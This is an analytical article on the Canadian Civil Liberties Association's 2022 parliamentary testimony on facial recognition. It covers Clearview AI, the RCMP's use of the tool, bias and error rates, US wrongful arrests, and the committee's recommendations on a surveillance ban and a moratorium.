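# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's 2022 testimony to Parliament on facial recognition

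## The committee's study and CCLA's appearance

On 24 March 2022, Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. The committee was studying facial recognition technology, software that compares images of faces to verify or identify a person. McPhail asked for a ban on using the technology for mass surveillance and a moratorium on its other uses, especially by police, until adequate legislation existed. She also asked for a privacy law grounded in human rights. In its 2022 report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*, the committee recommended that the government prohibit mass surveillance with the technology. It also recommended a federal moratorium on use by police and industry, with exceptions.

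### CCLA and the committee

CCLA is a national, non-partisan organization founded in 1964. It litigates before appellate courts, helps governments develop legislation and comments on Canadian law, according to McPhail and Audibert's *Consultation response* (2021), which CCLA and the London group Privacy International sent to the federal privacy commissioner. In March 2022, McPhail directed CCLA's privacy, technology and surveillance program.

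By then CCLA had campaigned on the subject for almost three years. In May 2019 it asked Toronto's police board for a moratorium, after the city's police had used FRT for a year without telling the public. CCLA called this "carding by algorithm", a reference to the police practice of stopping people in the street and recording who they are. It prefers the term "facial fingerprinting" for FRT because, as it explained in an early response to the Clearview AI affair, the software makes a mathematical model of a face that identifies a person as a fingerprint does. In January 2021 it published two studies of the technology and, according to IT World Canada, repeated its call for a moratorium. McPhail and Audibert's October 2021 paper contained, in nearly the same words, the four legal conditions that McPhail gave the committee five months later. It also warned that official guidance on how police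 should use FRT might draw attention away from the question of whether they should use it at all.

The committee consists of members of Parliament from four parties. It hears witnesses, takes written briefs and reports to the House of Commons. It offers non-binding recommendations for the House or the government to consider, and it can request a comprehensive response, as it did here. Parliament would still have to pass the law CCLA wanted.

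### Two kinds of matching

The same facial recognition software can do two different jobs. In one-to-one matching, it checks a face against the stored image of one known person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database of faces to identify someone, often without that person's knowledge. This gives it far more chances to wrongly match a lookalike, because it compares the face with many others. The Toronto Police Service uses one-to-many matching to compare stills from cameras near crime scenes with its mugshot database. Colin Stairs, the force's chief information officer, told the committee that the police disregard any result below a set score and must corroborate the rest by other means.

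One-to-one matching can still be risky, depending on how it is used. McPhail compared two examples. She said that unlocking a phone carries relatively little privacy risk, given appropriate built-in protections. The Liberal Party of Canada had used a similar tool in its nomination voting before the 2021 federal election, and she thought this was much riskier because the tool might be faulty or discriminatory and the vote was part of grassroots democracy. In June 2021, CCLA had called on the party to stop using the tool. McPhail said both tools had technical privacy protections, but their risks differed, which is why she also wanted rules suited to each setting.

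Cadillac Fairview, a commercial property company, put cameras inside information kiosks in its shopping malls and used software to estimate shoppers' age and gender, without identifying them and without their knowledge or consent. McPhail raised the case when a member asked about companies similar to Clearview AI. She was troubled that the company and its lawyers had decided in private that the practice was acceptable, and that the public found out only because of a glitch.

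### Clearview AI and the RCMP

The study grew out of Clearview AI's use of one-to-many matching on a very large scale. The American company collected pictures of faces from public web pages, including social media, and stored them indefinitely. A neural network turned each face into a vector, a numerical description with 512 data points. When a customer uploaded a photograph, the system computed its vector, compared it with every vector in a database of more than three billion images, and returned the matching pictures with links to their source pages. The company became widely known in January 2020, when the New York Times wrote about it.

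Two federal laws applied. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers the private sector, including Clearview. The Privacy Act covers federal government institutions, such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada oversees both laws but could not issue binding orders in 2022.

The commissioner investigated Clearview together with his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and they published their findings in February 2021 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Clearview had argued that it needed no consent because the pictures were publicly available, that any harm was hypothetical and comparable to that of a Google search for somebody's name, and that none of its activities took place in Canada. The commissioners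 rejected all of these arguments. They held that the legal exception for publicly available information does not cover pictures that a company takes from social media for an unrelated purpose. They also found that Clearview's purpose would have been inappropriate even with consent, because it was the mass identification and surveillance of people, the vast majority of whom would never have anything to do with a crime. To show that Clearview was active in Canada, they pointed to 48 accounts at Canadian police forces and other organizations, through which users had run thousands of searches.

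The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images of people in Canada and delete those it had. The company had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation, but it rejected the findings and later fought the provincial commissioners' orders in court.

When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked the RCMP in January 2020 whether it was using Clearview, the force wrongly answered that it was not. The next month, after someone stole Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP, the force admitted that it had been using the service. According to the office's June 2021 special report to Parliament, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward*, the RCMP had bought two licences for its child exploitation unit in October 2019, and its members had also opened 17 free trial accounts.

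It is still not clear how much the RCMP used its Clearview accounts. The force told the commissioner of 78 uses, while Clearview had logged 521 searches. In its *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021), the RCMP explained that it had counted investigative files, whereas Clearview had counted every search, and one child's case might need many searches. The commissioner thought this explanation conceivable but did not consider it a substitute for an accounting of the searches. About 6 per cent of the searches appeared to be for identifying victims, and the force had not accounted for about 85 per cent. In May 2022 an RCMP director general, Gordon Sage, told the committee that the 85 per cent were tests, which members ran on their own photographs or on those of celebrities. His explanation may be true, but it is hard to check. The RCMP had told the commissioner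 during his investigation that it could no longer trace individual searches because it had lost its access to Clearview in July 2020.

The legal dispute concerned section 4 of the Privacy Act, which lets a government institution collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of its programs or activities. The commissioner read "activity" to mean lawful activity, and concluded that the RCMP broke the Act by collecting images from Clearview that Clearview had gathered unlawfully. The RCMP replied that section 4 contains no express duty to check a supplier's compliance, that such a duty would be unreasonable, and that it lacked the expertise in PIPEDA to carry it out. The RCMP had a point about the wording, and Daniel Therrien, the commissioner at the time, conceded before the committee that the duty is only implicit. He argued that without it, a federal institution could hire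 a company to do what the law forbids the institution to do itself.

The RCMP never accepted that it had broken the law, though it agreed to all of the commissioner's recommendations and set up a program to vet new technologies before officers use them. CCLA (2021) saw "a pattern of obfuscation" by the force in the findings. The committee agreed with Therrien on the remedy, and its first recommendation is to amend section 4 to write the duty into the Act.

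### The study

The committee was already scrutinizing Clearview in March 2020, according to a Canadian Press story in Darpan, *NDP Calls For Moratorium On Clearview AI Facial Recognition Software* (2020). It questioned Therrien about FRT in May 2021. After that year's federal election, the new committee unanimously adopted a motion in December to study the technology and, more broadly, the growing power of artificial intelligence.

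The committee held nine public meetings between 21 March and 16 June 2022, heard 33 witnesses and received eight briefs. (The count includes Stairs and an RCMP officer, André Boileau, twice because each appeared at two meetings.) The witnesses included academics, the RCMP and the Toronto police, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Ontario and Quebec, Microsoft, the National Council of Canadian Muslims and the American Civil Liberties Union. The chair, the Conservative member Pat Kelly, tabled the report on 4 October 2022. Committee members had quarrelled about another matter on the day McPhail testified, but all four parties on the committee supported the report's 19 recommendations, as Kelly wrote in *Sixth Report of the Standing Committee* (2022).

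### The hearing of 24 March 2022

CCLA appeared at the second of the nine meetings. According to the official transcript, the committee's *Evidence* (2022), Kelly put all four witnesses on one panel to save time and gave each up to five minutes for an opening statement. Some members attended in person and others over Zoom.

Alex LaPlante of Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's artificial intelligence laboratory, spoke first, on her own behalf. She saw a lot of value in FRT and wanted regulation in proportion to risk, with testing and monitoring for as long as a system is in use. McPhail spoke second. The third witness was Françoys Labonté, head of the Computer Research Institute of Montréal. He said most Canadians would want to forbid cameras that track everybody, but he thought other cases were less clear. He asked whether a shopping centre that chose advertisements based on people's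 faces was so different from a website that did it with cookies. Tim McSorley spoke last, for the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 45 organizations. He asked for an immediate federal ban on facial recognition surveillance, reform of both privacy laws and stronger powers for the privacy commissioner.

McPhail and Labonté had the sharpest disagreement on the panel. Labonté had said that facial recognition technologies neither require nor involve personal information, because they only report whether a new image matches one already in the system. McPhail answered that the systems use faces, which Canadian privacy law treats as personally identifiable information. Labonté was describing only the matching step, which does not need a name. McPhail was right about the law, since the commissioner had found in the RCMP case that images of faces are personal information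 under the Privacy Act. If Labonté's description had settled the legal question, the privacy statutes would hardly have applied to the technology.

Six members questioned McPhail. Parm Bains, a Liberal from British Columbia, asked whether the Vancouver police had a policy on FRT. McPhail did not know. She said Toronto had recently adopted what CCLA believed to be the first such policy in Canada, and she had heard that other forces were waiting to see it before writing their own. Meanwhile, she said, several forces, including Vancouver's, were using algorithmic policing tools with no policy, or with none that the public could see. She had filed many access-to-information requests on the subject and found that getting answers was "like pulling teeth". She called the situation "a real crisis of accountability", a phrase the committee later included in its report. The RCMP's first answer to the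 privacy commissioner gives her judgment some support.

A little after four o'clock, Labonté's sound failed in the middle of an answer. Greg Fergus, a Liberal, then asked McPhail whether it would be better to ban the technology until a legal framework existed, but her connection failed too, and Kelly suspended the meeting. When it resumed, Fergus repeated his question and McPhail said yes. Minutes later the audio failed again, and Kelly suspended the meeting a second time.

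Soon after five o'clock, with half an hour left on the schedule, the Conservative Damien Kurek thanked the witnesses and moved that the committee take up conflicts of interest and lobbying in pandemic spending, and adopt a report on the subject from the previous Parliament. Fergus was furious and said members had been trying to get to facial recognition for three years. Iqra Khalid, also a Liberal, objected that the committee had defeated nearly the same motion in December, and challenged Kelly's ruling that it was in order. The committee upheld the ruling by six votes to five, and debate continued until bells called members to a vote in the House. Kelly did not get the unanimous consent needed to go on, and adjourned the meeting.

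The witnesses probably lost about a quarter of an hour of questions, since Kelly had expected the bells at roughly that time anyway. Kurek, early in the meeting, and Khalid, near its end, invited them to send further material in writing. McSorley's group filed a brief, but the list of briefs in Appendix B of the report includes none from CCLA. CCLA published McPhail's prepared text, *Oral Submission to the Standing Committee* (2022), which differs only slightly from what she said in the meeting. The committee's direct evidence from CCLA was therefore McPhail's five-minute statement and her answers to six members.

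## The argument that accurate facial recognition could be more dangerous

The committee had heard before McPhail testified that FRT works less well on some faces than on others. McPhail agreed, and said this was true of Black, brown, Indigenous, Asian, female and young faces. But she warned that the technology "may become even more dangerous" if developers solved this problem.

She reasoned that better software would not change whom the police watch or whom businesses treat unfairly. In her view, these are the same people whose faces the software now gets wrong. Software that identified them perfectly could therefore enable what she described to the committee as "more perfectly targeted discriminatory actions".

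Cynthia Khoo, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and at Georgetown University, had made a similar argument three days earlier. She said that unbiased algorithms would pose "an equal or even greater threat" to constitutional and human rights (Khoo, 2022, *Cynthia Khoo Delivers Testimony to the Standing Committee*). McSorley backed McPhail during the hearing, and Kurek told McPhail that the committee had needed to hear her point.

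McPhail said that accurate facial recognition might make things worse, but she offered no measurements. That is harder to show than that accuracy would not end discrimination, because more accurate software would also produce fewer false matches. Whether it would make things worse depends on how much harm comes from mistakes, how much comes from correct identifications, and whether the police would run more searches once they trusted the results.

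### The Charter rights

McPhail said that tools able to identify people everywhere would also harm rights other than equality. From the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution, and other laws, she listed:

- freedom of association and assembly
- freedom of expression
- freedom from unreasonable search and seizure by the state
- the presumption of innocence
- the rights to liberty and security of the person

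She explained only the presumption of innocence, saying that a database like Clearview's puts everyone in "a perpetual police lineup". Khoo explained some of the others, saying that people who lose their anonymity in public may stay away from protests and that a man who stalks a woman could use the technology to find her.

These examples support McPhail's claim better than the equality argument does. A protester has more to fear from software that recognizes her than from software that mistakes her for someone else, and a stalker gains nothing from a false match. In both cases the harm grows with accuracy, whatever group the victim belongs to.

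### Error rates, then and now

LaPlante told the committee that the best systems were 99.9% accurate and performed consistently across demographic groups. She said some other algorithms produced false positives, in which pictures of two different people are matched, 10 or even 100 times as often for women and racialized people. Both she and Labonté blamed training data that did not represent everyone equally.

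LaPlante also said that the software tends to do well on mug shots, which are often designed to account for different skin tones. But the 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose work she recommended, found that false positive rates on American law enforcement pictures were highest for Indigenous people, as the committee noted in its report.

In the report, Ana Brandusescu, an expert on AI governance, cited error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found these rates when they tested software that classifies faces as male or female. The rates show a serious bias, but they don't measure how often a police search finds the wrong person.

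Nestor Maslej of Stanford University told the committee in 2022 that some leading algorithms had error rates of 20% to 50% on certain tests in 2017, but that in 2021 none exceeded 3% and the best reached 0.1%. This progress might suggest that gaps in accuracy between groups would soon stop mattering in practice.

Recent evidence from Britain suggests otherwise. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, examined the software that police use to search their national database and found that in some circumstances it was more likely to match Black and Asian people wrongly than white people. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes Britain's police and crime commissioners, who knew of no harm to any individual but thought this was "more by luck than design". Gould represents Choudhury, whom police arrested after a false match.

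A committee of the UK Parliament cited a starker figure from the human rights organization Liberty, which said that at certain settings the software was 100 times as likely to produce a false positive for an Asian face as for a white one. In an earlier letter to the committee, a government minister emphasized that algorithms do not make decisions and pointed to manual safeguards. She also said the government had bought a new algorithm and would test it.

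The phrase "at certain settings" matters because users, such as the Toronto police, choose how high a similarity score must be to count as a match. Lowering that threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones, and the extra errors may fall mostly on one group. The British case also bears out a doubt McSorley raised in 2022, when he asked whether police would use the most accurate software or whatever companies marketed to them most heavily.

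Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a system checks many people. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York in England, told the committee that about 100,000 passengers a day travel through Heathrow Airport, and that 99% accuracy would mean 100 misidentifications a day. The correct number is 1,000, which strengthens his argument. Reducing it to 100 would require 99.9% accuracy, the figure LaPlante gave for the best systems. The arithmetic error appears in Jenkins's testimony on openparliament.ca (2022), and the committee reprinted it.

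### Wrongful arrests

Matthew Green of the New Democratic Party asked McPhail whether false positives had caused material harm to innocent people. She knew of no such case in Canada, and thought this was partly because police there had adopted the technology cautiously and used it in limited ways. In the United States, she said, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was suing in several states on behalf of misidentified men, all of them Black. Police had handcuffed one of the men, Robert Williams, and dragged him out of his home in front of his children.

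The list of known wrongful arrests in the United States has grown. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) summarizes a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives a higher count, which includes a woman who lost her job because of her arrest and is still trying to recover five years later. In Detroit, where police arrested Williams, three misidentifications led to lawsuits, a settlement in 2024 and stricter rules. Facial recognition searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

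No Canadian case of wrongful arrest involving FRT appears to have become public by December 2026. This is weak reassurance, because a suspect may never learn that the police used FRT to find him. Khoo said in 2022 that a wrongful arrest could easily happen in Canada, "if it hasn't already".

McPhail's explanation is also dated. The police of York, Peel and Halton, three regions near Toronto, now share a facial recognition network. Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* reports that Ottawa's police board approved a first step toward joining it in June 2026. The French company Idemia, which supplies the network's algorithms, also supplied the software behind the wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks, one of the men Khoo named, according to ID Tech Wire's *Ontario police agencies defend IDEMIA tech in light of 2019 wrongful arrest*. A police sergeant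 apparently authorized that arrest based on the match alone. The Peel and York forces say they will not make arrests that way.

The Toronto police gave the committee a similar assurance. Stairs said the force requires other evidence to support a match, chose its software to minimize racial bias, and has a technician look at the results of every search. Dubi Kanengisser, an adviser to the city's police board, said it would be unacceptable to arrest someone the software had misidentified if no person had confirmed the match.

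These are sensible precautions, but people make mistakes too. In testimony published by the Canadian House of Commons (2022), Jenkins called humans "surprisingly bad at identifying unfamiliar faces". He said this was also true of police staff and passport officials with many years of experience, and he put the error rate of well-trained passport staff at about 10%.

Checking a match with a witness may not help much either. Under Orlando police policy, a match is only a lead. Even so, officers relied on a decades-old mug shot to put a man named Burgess in a photo lineup, according to Right on Crime, a conservative American campaign for criminal justice reform. A hotel employee picked him out, and the state attorney later dropped the case. Software that searches a large database for similar faces is good at finding lookalikes, so the witness may well make the same mistake as the software.

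A high similarity score can also mislead officers. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the ACLU is suing two Florida police departments on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after the software returned a score of 93%. The score measures how similar two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person.

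All these arrests began with a false match. They are good evidence that mistakes ruin lives, but they do not support McPhail's claim that accurate software could be more dangerous. If anything, they count against it, because error-free software would not have given the police a reason to arrest these people.

### When the software makes no mistakes

An invented example illustrates her point. Suppose two groups have 100,000 members each, and the police have mug shots of 1,000 people from group A and 5,000 from group B. Cameras record 1,000 people from each group at random, and the police search the mug-shot database for all of them. Software that made no mistakes would identify about 10 people from group A and 50 from group B, so a member of group B would still be five times as likely to be identified.

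Now suppose the police had older software that recognized only half of the people in the database. It would have named about 5 people from group A and 25 from group B. The ratio is the same, but the gap between the groups is 20 people with the older software and 40 with the perfect software. In this sense, better software can do more harm to the group that the police already watch more closely.

The result changes if the older software also makes false matches. If it wrongly named another 30 people from group B, it would name 55 in all, more than the perfect software would. Members of group B who had never been in trouble with the police would prefer the perfect software. McPhail's argument is therefore strongest where false matches are already rare.

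A correct identification can also do good, for instance by helping the police find a violent criminal. It becomes unfair if group B has more mug shots because the police have stopped and charged its members more readily. If two people committed the same crime, the one from group B would then be more likely to get caught. Khoo told the committee that racial discrimination runs through all of Canadian criminal justice, from street checks to parole. But the committee's report has no figures on whose faces are in any Canadian mug-shot database, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect might be.

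Angelina Wang, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the committee that developers should collect more diverse pictures to reduce bias, but that doing so could exploit marginalized people by violating their privacy. The groups that are already surveilled the most would have to supply more pictures of their faces to make facial recognition work better.

### Phones, votes, mug shots and malls

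McPhail's own examples support her argument to very different degrees. The argument hardly applies to phones, because the owner wants the phone to recognize her and nobody loses if it works equally well for everybody. Labonté thought that people generally favour facial recognition for specific, clearly stated purposes whose benefits they understand, such as faster passport checks at airports.

One-to-one matching is more harmful when people cannot easily refuse it, but better software would often help there too. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, also of Princeton, had interviewed workers who must verify their faces to log in to their jobs. Some had to get out of their cars in dark parking lots and crouch in front of the headlights so that the system could detect their faces.

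The Liberal Party's nomination votes do not support the argument much better. McPhail objected that the tool might be faulty or discriminatory, and accurate software would remove much of that concern.

McPhail's argument fits police mug-shot databases best. She said that these old databases have "their own issues of bias and discrimination", which people have known about for a long time. Stairs saw little new in searching them. He compared the practice to taking testimony from witnesses, and said that the Toronto police used it only in major cases. That restriction limits how many people the searches affect, but the force's other precautions guard against false matches and don't change whose faces are in the database. Khoo wanted a judicial inquiry into whether the police should use mug shots for facial recognition at all, but the committee did not recommend one.

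McPhail expected Canadian judges to examine police use of facial recognition before long. They have begun to do so in the Kawall appeal at the Ontario Court of Appeal, where CCLA intervened in March 2026, according to CCLA's *Facial Fingerprinting*.

In the Cadillac Fairview malls, more accurate estimates of shoppers' age and gender would have let the company sort them more reliably. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU told the committee that American stores such as Walgreens use the technology to show customers advertisements chosen by age and gender, and that this could steer people toward products based on stereotypes. Still, the main wrong at Cadillac Fairview was that shoppers had not consented. This is the least developed part of McPhail's argument. She said "we know" who suffers discrimination from businesses, but she gave the committee no example of a company using FRT to discriminate accurately.

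### What the committee did with the argument

The committee quoted McPhail's argument at length in the first chapter of its report, and her list of Charter rights a page later. It noted that Khoo, McSorley, Wang and the law professor Kristen Thomasen also thought the technology would raise concerns even if it worked optimally. But the recommendations on bias and discrimination reflect little of this argument.

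Under Recommendation 9, the government would disclose any racial, age or other bias in its facial recognition software as soon as tests or live use revealed it. This would help with the problem the British laboratory found. But if the software worked equally well on everyone, there might be nothing to disclose, even when the police searched for one group far more often than another.

Recommendation 8 calls for more money to study how artificial intelligence affects different demographic groups, and to teach Canadians about digital technology and their privacy rights. Researchers could use the money to find out who is in the mug-shot databases and whom the police search for, though the committee did not specifically ask for that.

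Recommendation 13 comes closest to addressing McPhail's concern. It would update the Canadian Human Rights Act so that it covers "discrimination caused by the use of facial recognition technology". This wording includes the use of the technology as well as its errors, so a person singled out by accurate software could perhaps rely on it. But the Act applies to federal institutions and federally regulated businesses. It would cover the RCMP, while the Toronto police and most shopping malls fall under provincial human rights law. A victim would also have to discover that somebody had used the software and show that the use was discriminatory.

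None of the three recommendations deals directly with the harm that accurate systems can do. To prevent that harm, the government would have to limit the use of the technology however accurate it is, as McPhail proposed with her ban and moratorium.

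## The ban on mass surveillance and the moratorium

The ban that McPhail asked for would apply to mass surveillance and would have no end date. The moratorium would apply to what she called "more targeted uses", particularly by the police, and would last until Parliament passed an adequate law. According to the committee's *Evidence Number 012* (2022), the transcript of the hearing, that law would have to:

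- provide a clear legal framework for using the technology
- include rigorous accountability and transparency provisions
- require independent oversight
- create effective means of enforcement when somebody fails to comply

She did not expect every paused use to resume. She hoped the committee would ask whether Canada should use facial recognition, "not just when and how", and she told the Conservative member James Bezan that some uses would turn out to be impossible to make safe.

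McPhail did not say how strict the law had to be, or who would decide whether it met the four conditions. In practice, Parliament would decide by passing it. A government could end the pause quickly by passing a weak law and declaring the conditions met, or leave it in place indefinitely by doing nothing. Another difficulty, which Therrien pointed out and the committee recorded in its report, was that only legislation can impose a moratorium. Parliament would have had to pass one law to stop the police from using facial recognition while it wrote another.

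### Who would have to stop

McPhail described the moratorium a little differently each time a member asked about it. When Fergus raised the idea of a temporary ban and asked about private as well as public uses, she accepted it without naming an exception. She said people needed time for a long and difficult conversation about which uses might benefit them.

Bezan asked whether scraping protesters' pictures from social media and conducting mass surveillance with FRT violated civil liberties. CCLA's witness said she believed so, and repeated that CCLA wanted a complete ban on mass surveillance uses. She added that Canadians had not grappled with targeted uses either, such as police searches of mug shots.

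Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal, pressed McPhail hardest, pointing out that private companies make the technology and asking, "so who exactly are we putting a moratorium on?" McPhail answered that CCLA particularly wanted one for police and national security agencies, because their mistakes can alter a person's life. She thought a general moratorium would also be beneficial, since companies sell the same tools to public bodies and the two are subject to different privacy rules.

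McPhail made her priorities clear, but not how far the moratorium would extend. If it covered every private use, Canadians would have to stop unlocking their phones with their faces, a use she considered relatively low-risk. No one asked her whether the moratorium would go that far, though she probably did not intend it to.

Other supporters proposed narrower moratoriums. In the committee's *Evidence Number 011* (2022), Khoo limited hers to law enforcement because that was what she had researched, though she thought there might be good arguments for pausing other uses too. According to the committee's *Evidence Number 019* (2022), Rizwan Mohammad of the National Council of Canadian Muslims asked for a moratorium that covered use by the RCMP and all national security uses, but not consumer products.

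### Whether anyone would obey

Saks also doubted that a moratorium could work when the technology was already so widespread. McPhail conceded that compliance might be incomplete, and compared it to compliance with public health orders during the pandemic. She argued for trying anyway, because people's Charter rights were at risk every day. She also said the pause would give the government a chance to give the privacy commissioner the power to issue binding orders.

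This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an imperfect rule is worthless, but the commissioner could not order anybody to obey the moratorium until the government granted those powers. Parliament could have attached penalties to the moratorium itself, though McPhail did not propose any.

A police force may also not realize that a tool it uses includes facial recognition. Sage told the committee in May 2022 that the RCMP did not currently use FRT. As the committee noted, the force clarified in a July letter that it was using two tools with facial recognition, Spotlight and Traffic Jam, which search open websites for missing people and victims of sexual exploitation and human trafficking. The RCMP's new vetting program had not yet evaluated either tool. An officer who did not think of them as facial recognition could have broken a moratorium without knowing it.

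Bhandari said that at least 23 American cities had halted police or government use of facial recognition. Mustafa Farooq, the Muslim council's chief executive, told the committee that to the best of his knowledge the Vancouver police had adopted a moratorium after complaints, but he was not sure that police forces always did what they said they were doing.

### The American bill

When Kurek asked how legislators could protect Canadians, McPhail suggested a US Senate bill as a first step. Under S.3284, the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act, Congress would set up a commission to write guidelines for the technology. The committee described the bill as a moratorium on government use until rules were in place.

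The bill resembled her proposal in pairing the pause with a body responsible for ending it. Khoo similarly proposed that a judicial inquiry or national commission in Canada study the constitutional and human rights questions while police held off using the technology. But S.3284 covered only government use, so it was not a model for the general moratorium McPhail had endorsed. It was also a weak precedent. Introduced in February 2020, it never got beyond a Senate committee and lapsed when that Congress ended, more than a year before McPhail testified.

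### The case against a moratorium

The most persuasive argument against a moratorium was that a pause of several years could leave some exploited children in danger for longer. Sage said that facial recognition had helped the RCMP find a child victim after traditional methods had failed for nine or ten years. He considered it unfortunate that his investigators could no longer identify victims this way, and was waiting for the RCMP's vetting program to assess the technology.

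McPhail did not propose an exception for such cases, but Mohammad's council proposed one that would have let agencies use facial recognition with a judge's approval. Farooq, who distrusted the RCMP at least as much as CCLA did, acknowledged that the technology could be useful in child pornography cases. He compared the procedure he wanted to applying for a search warrant. Requiring a judge's approval seems better than an absolute pause, provided that judges can act quickly and the police tell them how the software works.

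Owen Larter, who worked on AI policy at Microsoft, wanted regulation instead of a moratorium. When Khalid asked him about pausing non-commercial uses, he replied that there was definitely a need for regulation, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Like CCLA, he wanted the law to prohibit indiscriminate mass surveillance. He also wanted it to make police forces publish their policies, and to require that the software be tested by independent parties and in the conditions where police would use it.

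Microsoft had, however, stopped selling facial recognition to local police in the United States. Larter said this was because the United States had no general privacy law, whereas Canada did. Green called this a double standard and told him that Canada's laws might not be adequate either. Larter denied there was a double standard and said he was not aware of any current contracts with Canadian police. His explanation undercuts his objection to a moratorium, because Microsoft had paused its own sales where it thought the law was too weak. McPhail used the same reasoning to support a moratorium, and the committee later found Canada's law inadequate.

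Stairs argued that the police had to balance public safety against human rights, and that Toronto's force did this by using the technology only in major cases. According to The Wire Report's *Toronto Police Service, RCMP disagree with moratorium on facial recognition technology* (2022), his force had no plans for a moratorium. However, its board had adopted a policy that February that classes facial recognition as high-risk. The police must therefore review a new facial recognition tool before they adopt it and track its effects for at least two years. The policy also bans tools that pose an extreme risk.

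As written, these rules meet some of McPhail's conditions, but a police board can rewrite its own policy. Thomasen objected that this policy treats algorithmic policing as inevitable. The office of Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, wanted clearer definitions of the risk levels.

Therrien's position was the closest to McPhail's. He opposed a complete moratorium but wanted a law that listed the purposes for which police could use facial recognition, such as solving serious crimes and finding missing children, and prohibited all others. He called these prohibitions a partial moratorium. Every permitted use would have to be necessary and proportionate. He also wanted independent oversight, with powers to audit and make orders, and rules on accuracy, retention and transparency.

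McPhail could have accepted most of that law. She and Therrien differed mainly over what the police should do before it passed. In guidance published in May 2022, he and his provincial and territorial colleagues told the police, among other things, to establish their legal authority before using the technology and to assess the privacy risks. CCLA had been wary of such guidance in its 2021 paper.

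Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who testified alongside Khoo, said that lawmakers should regulate the technology "with a scalpel, not an axe". Khoo agreed, but thought lawmakers needed time to work out how to do this, and that halting the technology in the meantime could be sound. This is the best argument for a moratorium, though it is weakest for urgent uses, such as a police search for a missing child.

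### Whether searching Clearview was mass surveillance

Almost everybody who addressed mass surveillance, including Larter, Stairs and Kanengisser, opposed it, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Sage did not believe that using facial recognition was in itself mass surveillance, even when the RCMP compared a picture with Clearview's three billion images. His colleague Paul Boudreau said the force did not use the technology for active surveillance or to capture mass protests.

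The privacy commissioners had found that Clearview's business amounted to mass surveillance, but they were referring to the company's collection of faces, while Sage was talking about a police search. Therrien told the committee he had no reason to doubt the RCMP's statement that it did not conduct mass surveillance, although he found its account of when it used facial recognition rather ambiguous.

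McSorley said the term "mass surveillance" caused trouble because the RCMP, which collects information about people online and keeps it in databases, would argue that it has a right to do so, while his coalition considers this a form of mass surveillance.

McPhail's image of a perpetual police lineup fits a definition of mass surveillance as keeping everyone's face ready for the police to search. Clearview's database meets that definition even when nobody is using it, whereas one search for one suspect would not count if the term meant following crowds of people as they move about. The first definition is more useful here because each search exposed millions of people who were not suspects to the risk of a false match, and the RCMP could not have made it unless Clearview had collected their pictures first. A ban that left the term undefined would let the police go on using Sage's definition.

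### Recommendations 11 and 18

The committee answered CCLA's requests mainly in two recommendations. Under Recommendation 11, the government would define in legislation the acceptable uses of facial recognition and other algorithmic technologies and prohibit other uses, "including mass surveillance". Under Recommendation 18, the government would impose a moratorium and develop a regulatory framework.

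| What CCLA asked for | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| A ban on mass surveillance uses | A ban, with no definition of mass surveillance (11) |
| A moratorium on targeted uses, above all by police and national security agencies | A moratorium on federal police and Canadian industries, with two exceptions (18) |
| A clear legal framework | A law on acceptable uses (11) and a framework covering uses, prohibitions, oversight and privacy (18) |
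| Accountability and transparency | "Proactive engagement measures", and either approval of a program or advance notice of its use (18) |
| Independent oversight | Oversight with powers to audit, though the word "independent" does not appear (18) |
| Effective enforcement | Powers to make orders (18) and clear penalties for police violations (4) |
| A pause until the law meets these conditions | A pause with no stated end (18) |

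The ban is nearly what McPhail requested. Recommendation 11 goes further in one way, because it would prohibit every use that the law did not define as acceptable. Police would therefore need Parliament's approval before using the technology in a new way.

The moratorium the committee recommended is much weaker than the one the CCLA requested. It would not apply to uses implemented "in confirmed consultation with" the privacy commissioner's office or "through judicial authorization". A judge can refuse authorization, but consultation does not require the commissioner's consent. On a literal reading, the RCMP could use a tool even after the commissioner told it the tool was unlawful. This was a real possibility, since the force had already rejected the commissioner's finding on Clearview.

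The committee took its wording on oversight almost directly from Therrien's testimony. He had asked for proactive engagement measures, program-level authorization or advance notification, and powers to audit and make orders. The committee combined the CCLA's pause with the law Therrien wanted, and added exceptions that made the pause easier for the police to accept.

### What the moratorium leaves out

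The only police covered by Recommendation 18 are "(Federal) policing services", which excludes most of the forces the witnesses had discussed. The Toronto and Vancouver police are municipal, so they could have continued using facial recognition without consulting federal authorities.

One reason for this is that the constitution makes the provinces responsible for municipal policing. But Parliament makes criminal law for the whole country. Tamir Israel, a lawyer at a technology law clinic, recommended amending the Criminal Code so that police could use facial recognition only to investigate serious crimes. Therrien said that a warrant requirement might also mean changing the Code. The committee recommended neither amendment, though either could have applied to municipal forces.

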